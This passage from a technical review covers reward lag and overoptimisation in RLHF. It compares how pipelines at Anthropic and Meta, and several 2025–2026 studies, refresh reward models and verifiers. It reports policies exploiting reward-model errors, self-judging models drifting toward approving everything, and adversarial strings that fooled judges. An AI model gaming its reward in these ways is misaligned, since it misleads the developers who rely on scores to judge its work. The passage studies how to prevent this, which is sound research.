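Zhang compared separate runs, so the experiment does not show what happens when developers swap the tests partway through. The closest evidence is an experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey that alternated a faulty verifier with a correct one. Policies that would otherwise have stalled recovered, though more slowly, when the correct verifier scored only every tenth step. Policies that would have collapsed needed the correct verifier every second step, and even then they kept producing the error that the faulty verifier rewarded.

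Repairs can also leave other loopholes open. In another study in the survey, researchers fine-tuned a judge on short strings that had fooled it. The average number of wrong acceptances per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had collapsed did so again. A new search still found strings that fooled the repaired judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

### Networks trained on verifier outcomes

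Developers can use a reliable checker to train a verifier for situations that the checker does not cover. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *VeriCUA* for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Screenshots may not show whether an agent saved the right file, so a judge model selects what to inspect and a second model inspects it. The team trained the judge on tasks whose outcomes a program could check, rewarding it for correct verdicts. It agreed with the true outcome 74.08% of the time on average across three benchmarks, compared with 68% to 70% for judges that were only prompted. The team then froze the judge and used it as the reward for training an agent, whose success rate rose by 3.21 points. During the agent's training, the judge is a frozen learned verifier, so reward lag can affect it as it affects a frozen reward model.

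PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards), a 2025 method, keeps its learned part, a process reward model, up to date. This model scores the steps of a response as well as its end. In each iteration, the policy writes solutions, the process reward model scores their steps, and an answer checker marks the solutions right or wrong. By default, the process reward model then trains on those marks, so the update affects its scores from the next iteration on. The marks take almost no effort to produce, so the model can retrain on the policy's newest outputs at every iteration. According to Gupta and Joshi, a process reward model that did not retrain lost accuracy as the policy learned.

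PRIME combines these step scores with the checker's verdict, and in such a combination the learned part can matter more than its weight suggests. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, use the sum

r = a·r_PRM + (1 − a)·r_verifier

where r_PRM is the process reward model's score and a is its weight. Take a = 0.5 and four correct responses that the process reward model scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The verifier gives each of them 1, so the totals are 0.95, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for the others. Those are the values that one correct and three wrong answers produced in the grid puzzle. When the verifier gives a whole group the same score, the process reward model alone determines the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. Retraining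 it can then reverse the direction of an update even though the verifier has not changed.

Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, uses verifier results to improve its grading of tasks that have no verifier. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, the model acts as a critic and compares its own responses against written criteria. Its developers keep updating the critic on current responses to tasks with checkable answers in mathematics and code. The verifiers provide independent evidence about those tasks, so the critic's judgement of essays improves only to the extent that what it learns from them carries over.

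Other developers revise the criteria and keep the judge fixed. The Allen Institute for AI used evolving rubrics to train DR Tulu, a model that searches the web and writes research reports. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a language model judge scores each response against it. During training, another language model compares the policy's current responses to a question and writes new criteria for strengths and faults that the rubric doesn't cover. The training program drops criteria that no longer separate good responses from bad ones. As the rubric changes, the same response can receive a different reward.

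There is some evidence that a better judge cannot replace this kind of revision. In one medical study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the share of newly credited criteria that a weak judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges comparing responses without the rubric still preferred the original model's to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had satisfied a rubric that left out much of what makes an answer good.

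### When a verifier supplies its own labels

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a policy judge its own responses against checklists, so the same weights wrote and judged them. They measured real progress on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. The team attributes the decline to the verifier drifting towards approving everything. A policy with a separate verifier can raise its reward only by writing responses that the verifier scores highly, but when the two share weights, an update can also make the verifier more lenient.

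Using a separate copy of the starting model as the verifier avoided the collapse for 200 steps, but the policy ended at 73.83%, so it learned nothing useful. The policy reached 82.41% in the same number of steps with a separate 20-billion-parameter verifier.

Dash and colleagues then stabilised the shared model with examples whose labels were known to be correct and a penalty for approving items in responses that had failed overall. With three votes per item, the model scored 75.56%. Adding the policy's recent responses, labelled by the verifier's own confident votes, raised the score to 76.27%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.02%. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they do not show whether the model would remain stable for 400 steps, the period over which the original version failed. The team reported using the self-labelled responses only alongside the correct labels.

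Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, separated the two kinds of failure in image generation. Their generator can also interpret images, and they used it to score how well each of its outputs matched the prompt. In some runs the scorer shared the weights being trained, and in others it stayed frozen. Three outside models, trained on human preferences, measured quality independently.

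Quality fell in both cases. Scores on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen verifier and 9.4 with the shared one. The researchers also tested how well each verifier ranked a fixed set of good and bad images. The shared verifier's score dropped from 0.812 to 0.630, where 0.5 is chance, while the frozen verifier's stayed at 0.812. But on the policy's current images, the frozen verifier's correlation with the outside models fell from 0.76 to 0.18, which made it nearly useless for judging them.

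Retraining the frozen verifier did not solve this, because the verifier supplied the labels itself. Chen and Pan trained the policy in five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they had the verifier label the policy's current images, retrained it on those labels and froze it again. Its agreement with the outside models recovered briefly after each retraining and then declined. Peak agreement fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

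### What the new labels must add

Retraining corrects a verifier only if some of the new labels contradict it. In the earlier length example, labellers' judgements of the longer responses changed w from 2 to −2. If the frozen reward model had labelled those responses instead, refitting would have given w = 2 again, because its labels, unlike the labellers' judgements, add no information about which responses are better.

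The labels must therefore come from something that the policy's updates cannot alter and that does not share the verifier's errors, but they need not cover every output. Chen and Pan locked the verifier early and had the three outside models score one output in sixteen, which produced better images than having an outside judge score every output. Most of the scored images were ones that a still-changing copy of the verifier rated much higher than the locked version did. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result in a system that otherwise used the policy's majority answers as labels. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

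The labels must also concern the quality that the reward is meant to measure. PRIME's process reward model can stay current on maths because a checker marks the policy's maths answers. If Kimi K2's critic began to overrate a certain style of essay, checking more maths answers would not reveal the error. Correcting it would require judgements of the essays, from people or from a judge without the same bias.

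## How pipelines refresh the reward model

People can supply labels that do not change when the policy is updated, but they label responses far more slowly than the policy generates them. Developers who rely on human labels therefore refresh the reward model in rounds, with hundreds of policy updates between rounds. Anthropic and Meta have each described such a pipeline in detail.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

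*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant with "iterated online" RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Each round has four steps.

1. Crowdworkers chat with the best policies so far. At each turn they see two responses and choose the more helpful one.
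2. The team adds these comparisons to the ones it already has.
3. It trains a new reward model on the combined data.
4. It trains a new policy against that reward model and deploys it for the next round.

Training for the new policy starts again from a context-distilled model, which is a language model fine-tuned to respond as though examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue came before the conversation. Only the comparisons carry over between rounds. If one policy has learned to exploit an error in its reward model, the next does not start with that behavior, although it can learn it again if the new reward model has the same error.

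Anthropic updated the policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. These weekly rounds added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, less than a fifth of the total of 118,000. Anthropic had already collected 44,000 comparisons of the context-distilled model's responses. The other 52,000 came from best-of-n sampling with the same model, usually with n = 16, which the team calls rejection sampling.

The team wanted comparisons of high-scoring responses because its reward models were least reliable on them. When tested only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, the models became less accurate as the threshold rose, likely in part because the data contained few such responses. A policy trained to score highly writes them routinely, and it can move far from the starting model to do so. *RLHF Workflow* notes that in Anthropic's runs the average ratio of a response's probability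 under the policy to its probability under the starting model exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. Choosing the best of 16 responses gives a KL divergence of only 1.8 by the formula for best-of-n sampling, so the responses in the rejection-sampling comparisons were much closer to the starting model.

Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses more alike, so comparing two of them provides less information. Anthropic partly compensated by deploying several policies at once, taken from different rounds and different points in a training run. Workers' choices between these policies' responses also showed which policies were better.

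The weekly rounds added comparisons for helpfulness only. They added none to Anthropic's separate set of 44,000 comparisons from red-teaming, in which workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two. Earlier in the project, many policies had given the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness, and they partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

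More red-teaming comparisons of the same kind might not have solved the problem. When workers pick the more harmful response at each turn, they steer the conversation away from good handling of a harmful request, so the data rarely include good responses from later in such conversations. When labeling helpfulness, workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, and a reward model retrained on their new choices would learn the same preference.

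### What Anthropic's experiments measured

Bai and colleagues checked for overoptimization without collecting more human labels. They split the comparisons gathered before the weekly rounds into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other one did, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to one half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

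The team acknowledges that the test can miss errors the two reward models share. Both halves of the data came from the same earlier models, so neither covers what the policy writes later. In the length example, both halves would give w = 2, so both reward models would wrongly score 350 words above 250. The 150,000-sample figure therefore marks only where errors peculiar to one half of the data became visible. Errors caused by the change in the policy's responses may have begun earlier.

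Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the weekly rounds to one trained only on the earlier data, but its training also differed in other ways. The dataset was about 20% larger, the reward model accepted up to 2,048 tokens of conversation instead of 1,024, and PPO made more passes over each batch. To remove these differences, the team trained two more reward models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only comparisons of the context-distilled model's responses. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from rejection sampling and 15,000 from the weekly rounds. The team then trained one policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed data.

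This result is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful than the same number of comparisons of weaker ones. It doesn't test replacing the reward model during training, because each of the two policies trained against a single frozen reward model. It also doesn't separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of rejection sampling, which supplied another third of the mixture. The team adds that its crowdworkers probably improved over the project, which would have made the later labels more accurate as well.

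The reward model trained on all the data agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons from the context-distilled model, 70% from rejection sampling and 67% from the weekly rounds. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of telling good responses apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfect reward model agrees with the labeller only 73% of the time when two scores differ by 1, and 62% when they differ by 0.5. The drop does not show reward lag, because this reward model had trained on comparisons from all three sources. A test of reward lag would compare it with an earlier reward model on the same comparisons from the weekly rounds.

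Even the refreshed reward model greatly overestimated the policy's progress. The team converted the reward model's scores to Elo ratings, where a score difference of 1 equals about 174 points, and compared them with ratings calculated from crowdworkers' choices. Much of the gap arose because the reward model's predictions were based on single responses to conversations that other models had written, while crowdworkers judged whole conversations with the policies.

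A gap between predicted and human ratings can also arise even if the reward model is up to date, because its scores may not add up across several comparisons. Suppose one policy leads a second by 2 points and the second leads a third by 2. Each lead implies that people will prefer the higher-scoring policy 88% of the time, and both predictions may be accurate. But the combined 4-point lead implies that people will prefer the first policy to the third 98% of the time, which may be too high.

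### Llama 2's labels and versions

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger version of this cycle at Meta. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and rated how much better their choice was. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The last three batches made up 45% of the total.

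Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected new comparisons from the latest version of its chat model because the team believed that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on a new policy's responses. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and kept older labels and open-source comparisons in the training data for both. As the policies improved, annotators had trouble choosing the better response in more and more pairs. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with them on 80.7% of pairs where one response was significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where the difference was negligible or uncertain. As in Anthropic's tests, a reward model can score worse on newer comparisons because they are harder.

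The team trained five successive versions of the policy with reinforcement learning, V1 to V5. Up to V4 it used only rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning:

1. The most recent policy writes K responses to each prompt.
2. The best reward model available at the time scores them.
3. The team fine-tunes a model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

After V4, it added PPO, starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced. In rejection sampling, all the responses come from a policy that exists before fine-tuning begins, so annotators can compare some of that policy's responses before the reward model scores the rest. PPO changes the policy with every update, so the reward model has to score responses from policies whose responses no annotator has seen.

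Meta used 512 responses per PPO iteration and ran 200 to 400 iterations, stopping early based on results on held-out prompts. The reward model therefore scored about 102,000 to 205,000 responses per run. At about 330 seconds per iteration, a run with the 70-billion-parameter model took 18 to 37 hours, much less than the week between batches of labels. Ziegler and colleagues averaged 195 batches per reward model, close to Meta's minimum of 200 iterations, but the tasks and models differ too much to suggest a general rule.

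### Forgetting, temperature and reward scale

V3 learned only from responses that V2 had written, and it was worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines. Meta calls this forgetting, but the team says it started each new version from the base model, so V3 did not lose the skill by training over V2's weights. More likely, V3's training data contained few good rhymes, either because V2 seldom wrote them or because the reward model seldom chose them.

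For later versions, the team added the best responses from all earlier versions to the policy's training set. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the forgetting and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures, and they had noticed the forgetting by reading the model's output. Keeping old comparisons to train the reward model is a separate practice. Meta had done that all along, and it did not prevent V3 from getting worse at rhyming.

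The team also had to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Rejection sampling works only if the K responses differ, and reinforcement learning tends to make them more alike. Meta looked for the temperature that gave the highest reward among up to 100 responses and found that it changed during training. For one policy trained with reinforcement learning, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when sampling 10 to 100 responses. At the same temperature, later versions gave increasingly similar answers to factual questions, but their responses to creative prompts stayed varied.

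Meta combined the scores from its two reward models before using them in PPO. It used the safety score if the team had marked the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It then converted the result from a number between 0 and 1 to an unbounded score and whitened it, which usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If a reward model gives four responses scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its replacement gives them 2, 4, 6 and 8, whitening turns both sets into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

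Meta whitened the scores to make training more stable and to balance them against the KL penalty. In a pipeline that replaces its reward models, whitening also keeps the effect of a given β equally strong when the spread of the scores changes, as when it doubles in the example. Whitening cannot offset changes in how the reward model ranks the responses, which retraining is meant to produce.

### What Meta checked and what it did not ablate

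Meta chose between candidate policies mainly by their scores from its latest reward models, and later confirmed the major versions with human evaluation. Because a policy may learn to exploit the reward model that trains it, the team also scored its policies with a more general reward model trained on open-source comparisons. The team saw no divergence between the two sets of scores, and suggested that the repeated updates might be helping to prevent it.

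This check resembles Anthropic's split-data test, but its two reward models were trained on more varied sources, so it could reveal errors that came from Meta's own labels. It might still miss errors in the open-source comparisons, because Meta's main reward models were also trained on such data.

Other evaluators rated Llama 2-Chat less favourably than Meta's reward models did. By the reward models' scores, it beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety in more than half of comparisons after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version's win rate was lower but still above 60%. Human evaluators, using a different set of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 36% of cases and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and judged 31.5% to be ties. The three results come from different prompts and methods, so their differences do not directly measure the reward models' error.

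Touvron and colleagues report ablations of the loss used to train the reward models, but their account of the five versions doesn't compare matching runs with old and new reward models. Between versions, Meta changed the labels, the reward model, the prompts and the pool of old samples, and later added PPO. It also asked annotators to write harder prompts over time, which lowered the scores of responses in later batches. The versions improved, but how much of the improvement came from refreshing the reward model can't be determined from these comparisons. The suggestion that repeated updates prevented a divergence is also untested.

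### New samples with an old reward model

*RLHF Workflow* describes a pipeline that its developers call online and iterative, although they trained its reward model only once. They used open-source comparisons because they could not afford to collect human labels during training. They trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which increases the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reinforcement learning step. They used the reward model only to decide which responses were preferred.

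The developers ran three iterations with 20,000 new prompts in each. The current policy generated a set of responses to every prompt, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. The reward model ranked each set, and the highest and lowest responses became a new comparison. The developers then used DPO to train the previous iteration's policy further on all the comparisons so far. The reference model was always the one the project had started from.

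After three iterations, the policy won 31.3% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that uses an automatic judge and corrects for length. DPO without the iterations won 22.5%, and the starting model won 10.2%. New samples can therefore help even when the reward model stays the same.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training language models for mathematics, found a similar benefit with a fixed answer checker. It compared fine-tuning on correct solutions from the initial model with fine-tuning on correct solutions from the current policy. The two methods performed about equally well early in training, when the current policy was still similar to the initial model, but using the current policy's solutions was clearly better later.

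The labels in *RLHF Workflow* cannot correct the reward model, because the reward model produces them. The reward model had a slight tendency to score longer responses higher, with an average correlation of 0.06 between length and score. The trained policy wrote much longer responses than the starting model, and the developers suspected this tendency was a cause. They tested a reward that subtracts a penalty proportional to length. This works for a bias that developers have already noticed and can measure, but new human comparisons might also reveal errors that nobody had thought to look for.

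### Refreshing from checked answers

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a procedure that retrains the reward model, using labels based on whether an answer is correct. Its developers trained a reward model on the results of the correctness check instead of using the check itself as the reward. This lets GRPO reinforce some responses more strongly than others according to their scores, but it also causes reward lag, so the developers retrain the reward model. Each iteration of their procedure has four steps.

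1. The program makes a copy of the current policy, which serves as the new reference model.
2. The policy trains with GRPO for a set number of steps, and the current reward model scores its responses.
3. The policy's responses supply new training data for the reward model.
4. The reward model continues training on the new data together with 10% of the historical data.

The policy then resumes training from where it stopped. The old data in the last step help the reward model keep ranking responses that the policy no longer writes. Anthropic and Meta addressed the same risk of forgetting by combining all their new comparisons with older ones.

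Automatic labels also make much larger refreshes possible. The main GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 responses to each, so one pass over the questions would produce 9.2 million responses. In contrast, Meta's annotators made 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weeks.

### Llama 3 and more recent projects

Public information about later models is less consistent. *RLHF Workflow* lists rejection sampling, DPO and PPO as the methods behind Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 models. That list does not show whether or how often Meta retrained the reward model between rounds.

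DeepSeek moved away from learned reward models for reasoning tasks. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in 2025, was trained with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. The developers avoided a neural reward model because they had found that it "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. They also rejected process reward models, partly because these would need a retraining pipeline, which *DeepSeekMath* had described about a year earlier.

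The PRIME, Kimi K2 and DR Tulu teams in 2025, and Chen and Pan in 2026, still refreshed a learned reward or the criteria behind it, but they used automatic checks or other models instead of new human labels. These projects don't show how many developers of chat assistants still retrain reward models on new human comparisons.

The four pipelines below all generated new samples in every round, but they differed in what else they renewed.

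| Pipeline | New labels | Reward model | How often | Starting policy for each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers' comparisons of recent policies, for helpfulness only | Retrained on old and new comparisons | About weekly, for five weeks | The context-distilled model |
| Touvron and colleagues | Annotators' comparisons of recent policies, for helpfulness and safety | Retrained on old and new comparisons | Labels weekly in 14 batches; five versions of the policy | The base model; PPO then continued from the result of rejection sampling |
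| *RLHF Workflow* | The reward model's own rankings | Trained once | New samples and rankings in each of three iterations | The previous iteration's policy |
| *DeepSeekMath*, iterative GRPO | Labels based on whether answers are correct | Trained further on new data and 10% of the old | Once per iteration | The previous iteration's policy |

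## Choices in retraining: data, starting policy and timing

Anthropic restarted its policy in every round and kept all its comparisons, while the *DeepSeekMath* team continued its policy and kept only a tenth of the old data. Neither team tested the alternatives, but Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using models small enough to train many times.

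The policy has 410 million parameters and starts as a model fine-tuned on demonstrations (the supervised model). The reward models have 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaces human labellers. Each of the four rounds has four steps.

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The gold reward model picks the better response in each pair.
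3. The team trains a new reward model, always starting from the same network.
4. PPO trains the policy against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

The team ran eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four. Every 300 steps, it measured the policy's gold score on 2,000 prompts kept out of training. With β at 0.0001, the KL penalty subtracted only 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 200, so it did little to prevent overoptimisation. In the first round, the policies overoptimised, and their gold scores fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200.

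The gold reward model also measures the results, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the runs can't show errors that human labellers would introduce.

### Which comparisons to keep

Wolf and colleagues tested reward models trained on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on 1,000 sampled from all rounds so far, and on every comparison so far (4,000 by the last round). In this test, the policy always restarted from the supervised model. Training on every comparison gave the highest gold scores, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Sampled comparisons did slightly better than the latest ones. All three prevented the collapse seen in the first round.

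These results separate the benefit of fresh comparisons from the benefit of having more of them. The reward model trained on only the latest data had no more comparisons in round four than in round one, so its improvement came from comparing a more recent policy's responses, though this was the setting with only four seeds. The full and sampled datasets both mixed old and new comparisons, but the full dataset was four times as large, so its advantage came mainly from size. However, training the reward model on the full dataset takes longer every round.

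*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for fresh comparisons in experiments on a much larger policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. In the offline method, the initial policy wrote all the responses for comparison. In the periodic method, the newest policy wrote them, and after every 25,600 choices the team trained a new reward model on all the data and trained a new policy starting from the initial one. With the same number of choices, the policy from the periodic method beat the initial policy far more often than the policy from the offline method did.

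The earlier length example shows why old comparisons still matter when the policy restarts. Suppose the reward model can now represent a curve, aL + bL², where L is the length in hundreds of words and the true reward is 4L − L². The latest comparisons, between 250 and 350 words, require

a + 6b = −2

The true values, a = 4 and b = −1, satisfy this equation, but so does the straight line with a = −2 and b = 0. A restarted policy writes 50 or 150 words again, and the straight line would train it to write even less. The old comparisons, between 50 and 150 words, add the equation

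a + 2b = 2

As a restarted policy trains, it again produces the kinds of responses that earlier policies wrote, so its reward model has to be accurate on all of them.

If the team fitted a straight line to only the latest comparisons, this example would never settle. The restarted policy would write very short responses, labellers would prefer the longer ones, and the next reward model would favour length again. Wolf and colleagues discuss when retraining does settle, and call a reward model stable if retraining it on the responses of a policy trained against it gives the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees convergence to such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning generally breaks that condition. In the length example, moving w from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses the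 direction of training. The team's runs on the latest data improved instead of cycling, so their reward models evidently generalised better than a straight line would.

### Combining reward models

Developers can also keep the earlier reward models and combine their scores. Wolf and colleagues tried the mean score, the minimum score, and a single network made by averaging the earlier networks' weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, the mean and the averaged network did about as well as the newest reward model alone, and no combination matched training on all the comparisons. Taking the mean or the minimum also requires running every reward model on every response.

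In the length example, the first reward model scores a response 2L and its replacement scores it −2L. The mean of the two scores is zero at every length, whereas a single model fitted to both sets of comparisons can correctly place the peak at 200 words. The minimum of the two scores can also have a peak, but its position depends on an arbitrary constant added to the scores. The peak is at 200 words if the replacement's score is 8 − 2L, but at 100 words if it is 4 − 2L, which fits the comparisons equally well.

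With 160-million-parameter reward models, the mean and the minimum improved substantially, and by the fourth round they performed nearly as well as training on all the comparisons. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on reward model size. Tests at two small sizes can't establish which method would work best with billions of parameters.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the supervised model, continuing from the previous round's policy, and starting somewhere between the two. The intermediate option interpolates between the weights of two networks:

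start of round k = (1 − λ) · start of round k − 1 + λ · policy after round k − 1

With λ = 0 the policy always restarts, and with λ = 1 it continues.

Restarting was the most robust choice. With sampled comparisons, restarted policies improved in every round. Continued policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Interpolated policies improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Larger reward models helped interpolation considerably, and the team suggests interpolation might catch up with restarting after more rounds.

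The team attributes the failure of continued policies partly to a loss of variety in their responses. An accurate new reward model can reinforce a good response only if the policy writes it. PPO sampled 256 responses per batch in these runs, so if earlier training had reduced the probability of a good kind of response to 1 in 10,000, the policy would write one about once in 39 batches. The supervised model may still write such responses often. Restarting from it reverses the loss of variety, and the comparisons from earlier rounds preserve some of what was learned about quality.

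*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses a theoretical version of this recipe. In each round, the learner fits a reward to all the data collected so far, then derives a new policy from that reward and the original reference model. Only the comparisons carry over to the next round, as in Anthropic's recipe.

Restarting the policy each round means relearning what the previous policy had already learned. Continuing to train the same policy can also work well. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. A copy of each model graded the responses. At fixed intervals, a stronger Claude model wrote detailed assessments of the policy's latest responses, and the team fine-tuned the grader on them,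 then continued training the policy.

Ye and Benton measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from training directly on the stronger model's scores. Training with refreshed graders achieved about 80% or 100% on stories, depending on the number of assessments, and 100% on research plans. Training with graders that were prompted but never fine-tuned achieved 8% and 39%. This gap reflects both fine-tuning and refreshing. The team ran only one or two seeds per method.

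Their graders were more robust than Wolf and colleagues' reward models, so there was less damage to undo in the policies. Ye and Benton also found overoptimisation difficult to reverse. When they updated a grader by rewriting its prompt, they checked the policy every 50 steps and stopped training to update the grader if the stronger model's scores had dropped significantly. Even then, updates after the first brought little improvement with Qwen3-8B. The new prompts' scores on the optimised policy's stories generally agreed less with the stronger model's than the first prompts' scores had on the original policy's stories.

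The online method of Asghari and colleagues also continues training from the current policy, updating both the policy and the reward model after every 64 choices. According to the team, earlier methods of this kind work for a time and then collapse. The team prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. The signal for a response is normally its predicted chance of being preferred minus one half, so a pair of responses might get 0.2 and −0.2. Adding 0.01 would make these 0.21 and −0.19. Using an earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

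Continuing from the current policy seems workable when developers can refresh the reward model or stop training before the policy overoptimises badly. Restarting is safer when they can't tell whether this overoptimisation has happened.

### Why the gains flattened

In Wolf and colleagues' runs, most methods gained little after the third round. When the reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far and the policy was restarted each round, the reward model's scores moved closer to the gold scores each time, leaving less error for the next round to correct. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method. The distributions of the two sets of scores still diverged at high KL, even where the averages were close.

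Each round also adds less new information relative to the old. The second round doubles the number of comparisons, the third adds 50% and the fourth adds 33%. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, the attainable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 raises the gain by only about 10%. The formula leaves out the benefit of fresher comparisons, so it explains only part of the pattern.

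Restarting may impose a further limit. Every policy had 410 million parameters and trained for 6,000 steps from the same starting point, so a better reward model could improve the result only as far as one such run allows. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed, and more than three rounds might help with a larger policy or with more than 1,000 comparisons per round.

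### Retraining on old labels

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, reweighted to match the current policy. Suppose the first policy π₁ wrote the labelled responses, and let y₁ be the preferred response and y₂ the other. The probability that this labelled pair appears in the dataset is

P(x) · π₁(y₁ | x) · π₁(y₂ | x) · P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x)

If the current policy πₜ had written the responses, πₜ would replace π₁. The prompts and the labellers' preferences would stay the same, so those two factors cancel when we divide the new probability by the old one. The weight for the pair is

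w = [πₜ(y₁ | x) · πₜ(y₂ | x)] / [π₁(y₁ | x) · π₁(y₂ | x)]

If the current policy πₜ is three times as likely as the old policy to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 6. Multiplying each pair's loss by its weight makes the expected loss on the old data equal to the expected loss on new pairs from πₜ. The weight is the joint importance ratio of the two responses, used here to correct the reward model's training data instead of the policy's update.

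Exact weights are impractical for long responses. A pair whose log ratio is 100 would have a weight of about 10⁴³ and outweigh the rest of the dataset. The team's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so weights this large make the estimate unreliable. The team therefore raises the weights to the power 0.001 and applies a second kind of smoothing.

The team calls each period of training with one reward model a stage. After 100,000 responses, it calculates the weights and trains a new reward model on the original comparisons. It then resets the value function and the optimizer, because both were fitted to the old reward. The current policy becomes the new reference model for the KL penalty, and the policy continues training from where it stopped.

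The main experiments compare this method with an ordinary run that uses one reward model. They use scores from a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to measure how often the policy's responses beat the reference responses.

| Task and policy | One reward model | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
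| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The 6.9-billion-parameter policy used GRPO, and the others used PPO. Only the first row averages three seeds. Its gain of 10.7 points is much larger than the standard deviations, which were 2.7 points for ordinary PPO and 1.7 for three stages. For summarization, the ordinary PPO runs lasted as long as three stages, so retraining did not benefit from extra policy training. Retraining raised the total time for the smallest policy from 549 to 653 minutes.

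The method also worked when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge. The win rate was 57.0% with ordinary PPO, 62.9% with two stages and 70.4% with three. In a single-seed test with the gold reward model, the win rate was 71.7% after three stages, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. The gains flattened here too, although the policy never restarted.

Differences in the experiments could explain why these continued policies did better than Wolf and colleagues'. Ackermann and colleagues trained their reward models on about 278,000 comparisons, while Wolf's team collected 1,000 per round. Ackermann's team also used a β of 0.05 or more, at least 500 times the value Wolf's team used. Both differences should reduce overoptimisation, so Ackermann's policies may never have become as hard to correct as Wolf's.

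Ackermann and colleagues also compared their method with one that retrains the reward model on automatically labeled responses from the current policy. The policy generates ten responses to each prompt, and a language model groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has at least four members, a response from it is labeled better than one from another group. On summarization with Pythia 1B, this automatic labeling method won 57.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, though its results varied widely between seeds. The labels favor the policy's most common responses, so they can't correct an error that has already become common.

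### What produced the improvement

An ablation on one seed tested parts of the method separately.

| Summarization, Pythia 1B, one seed | Win rate |
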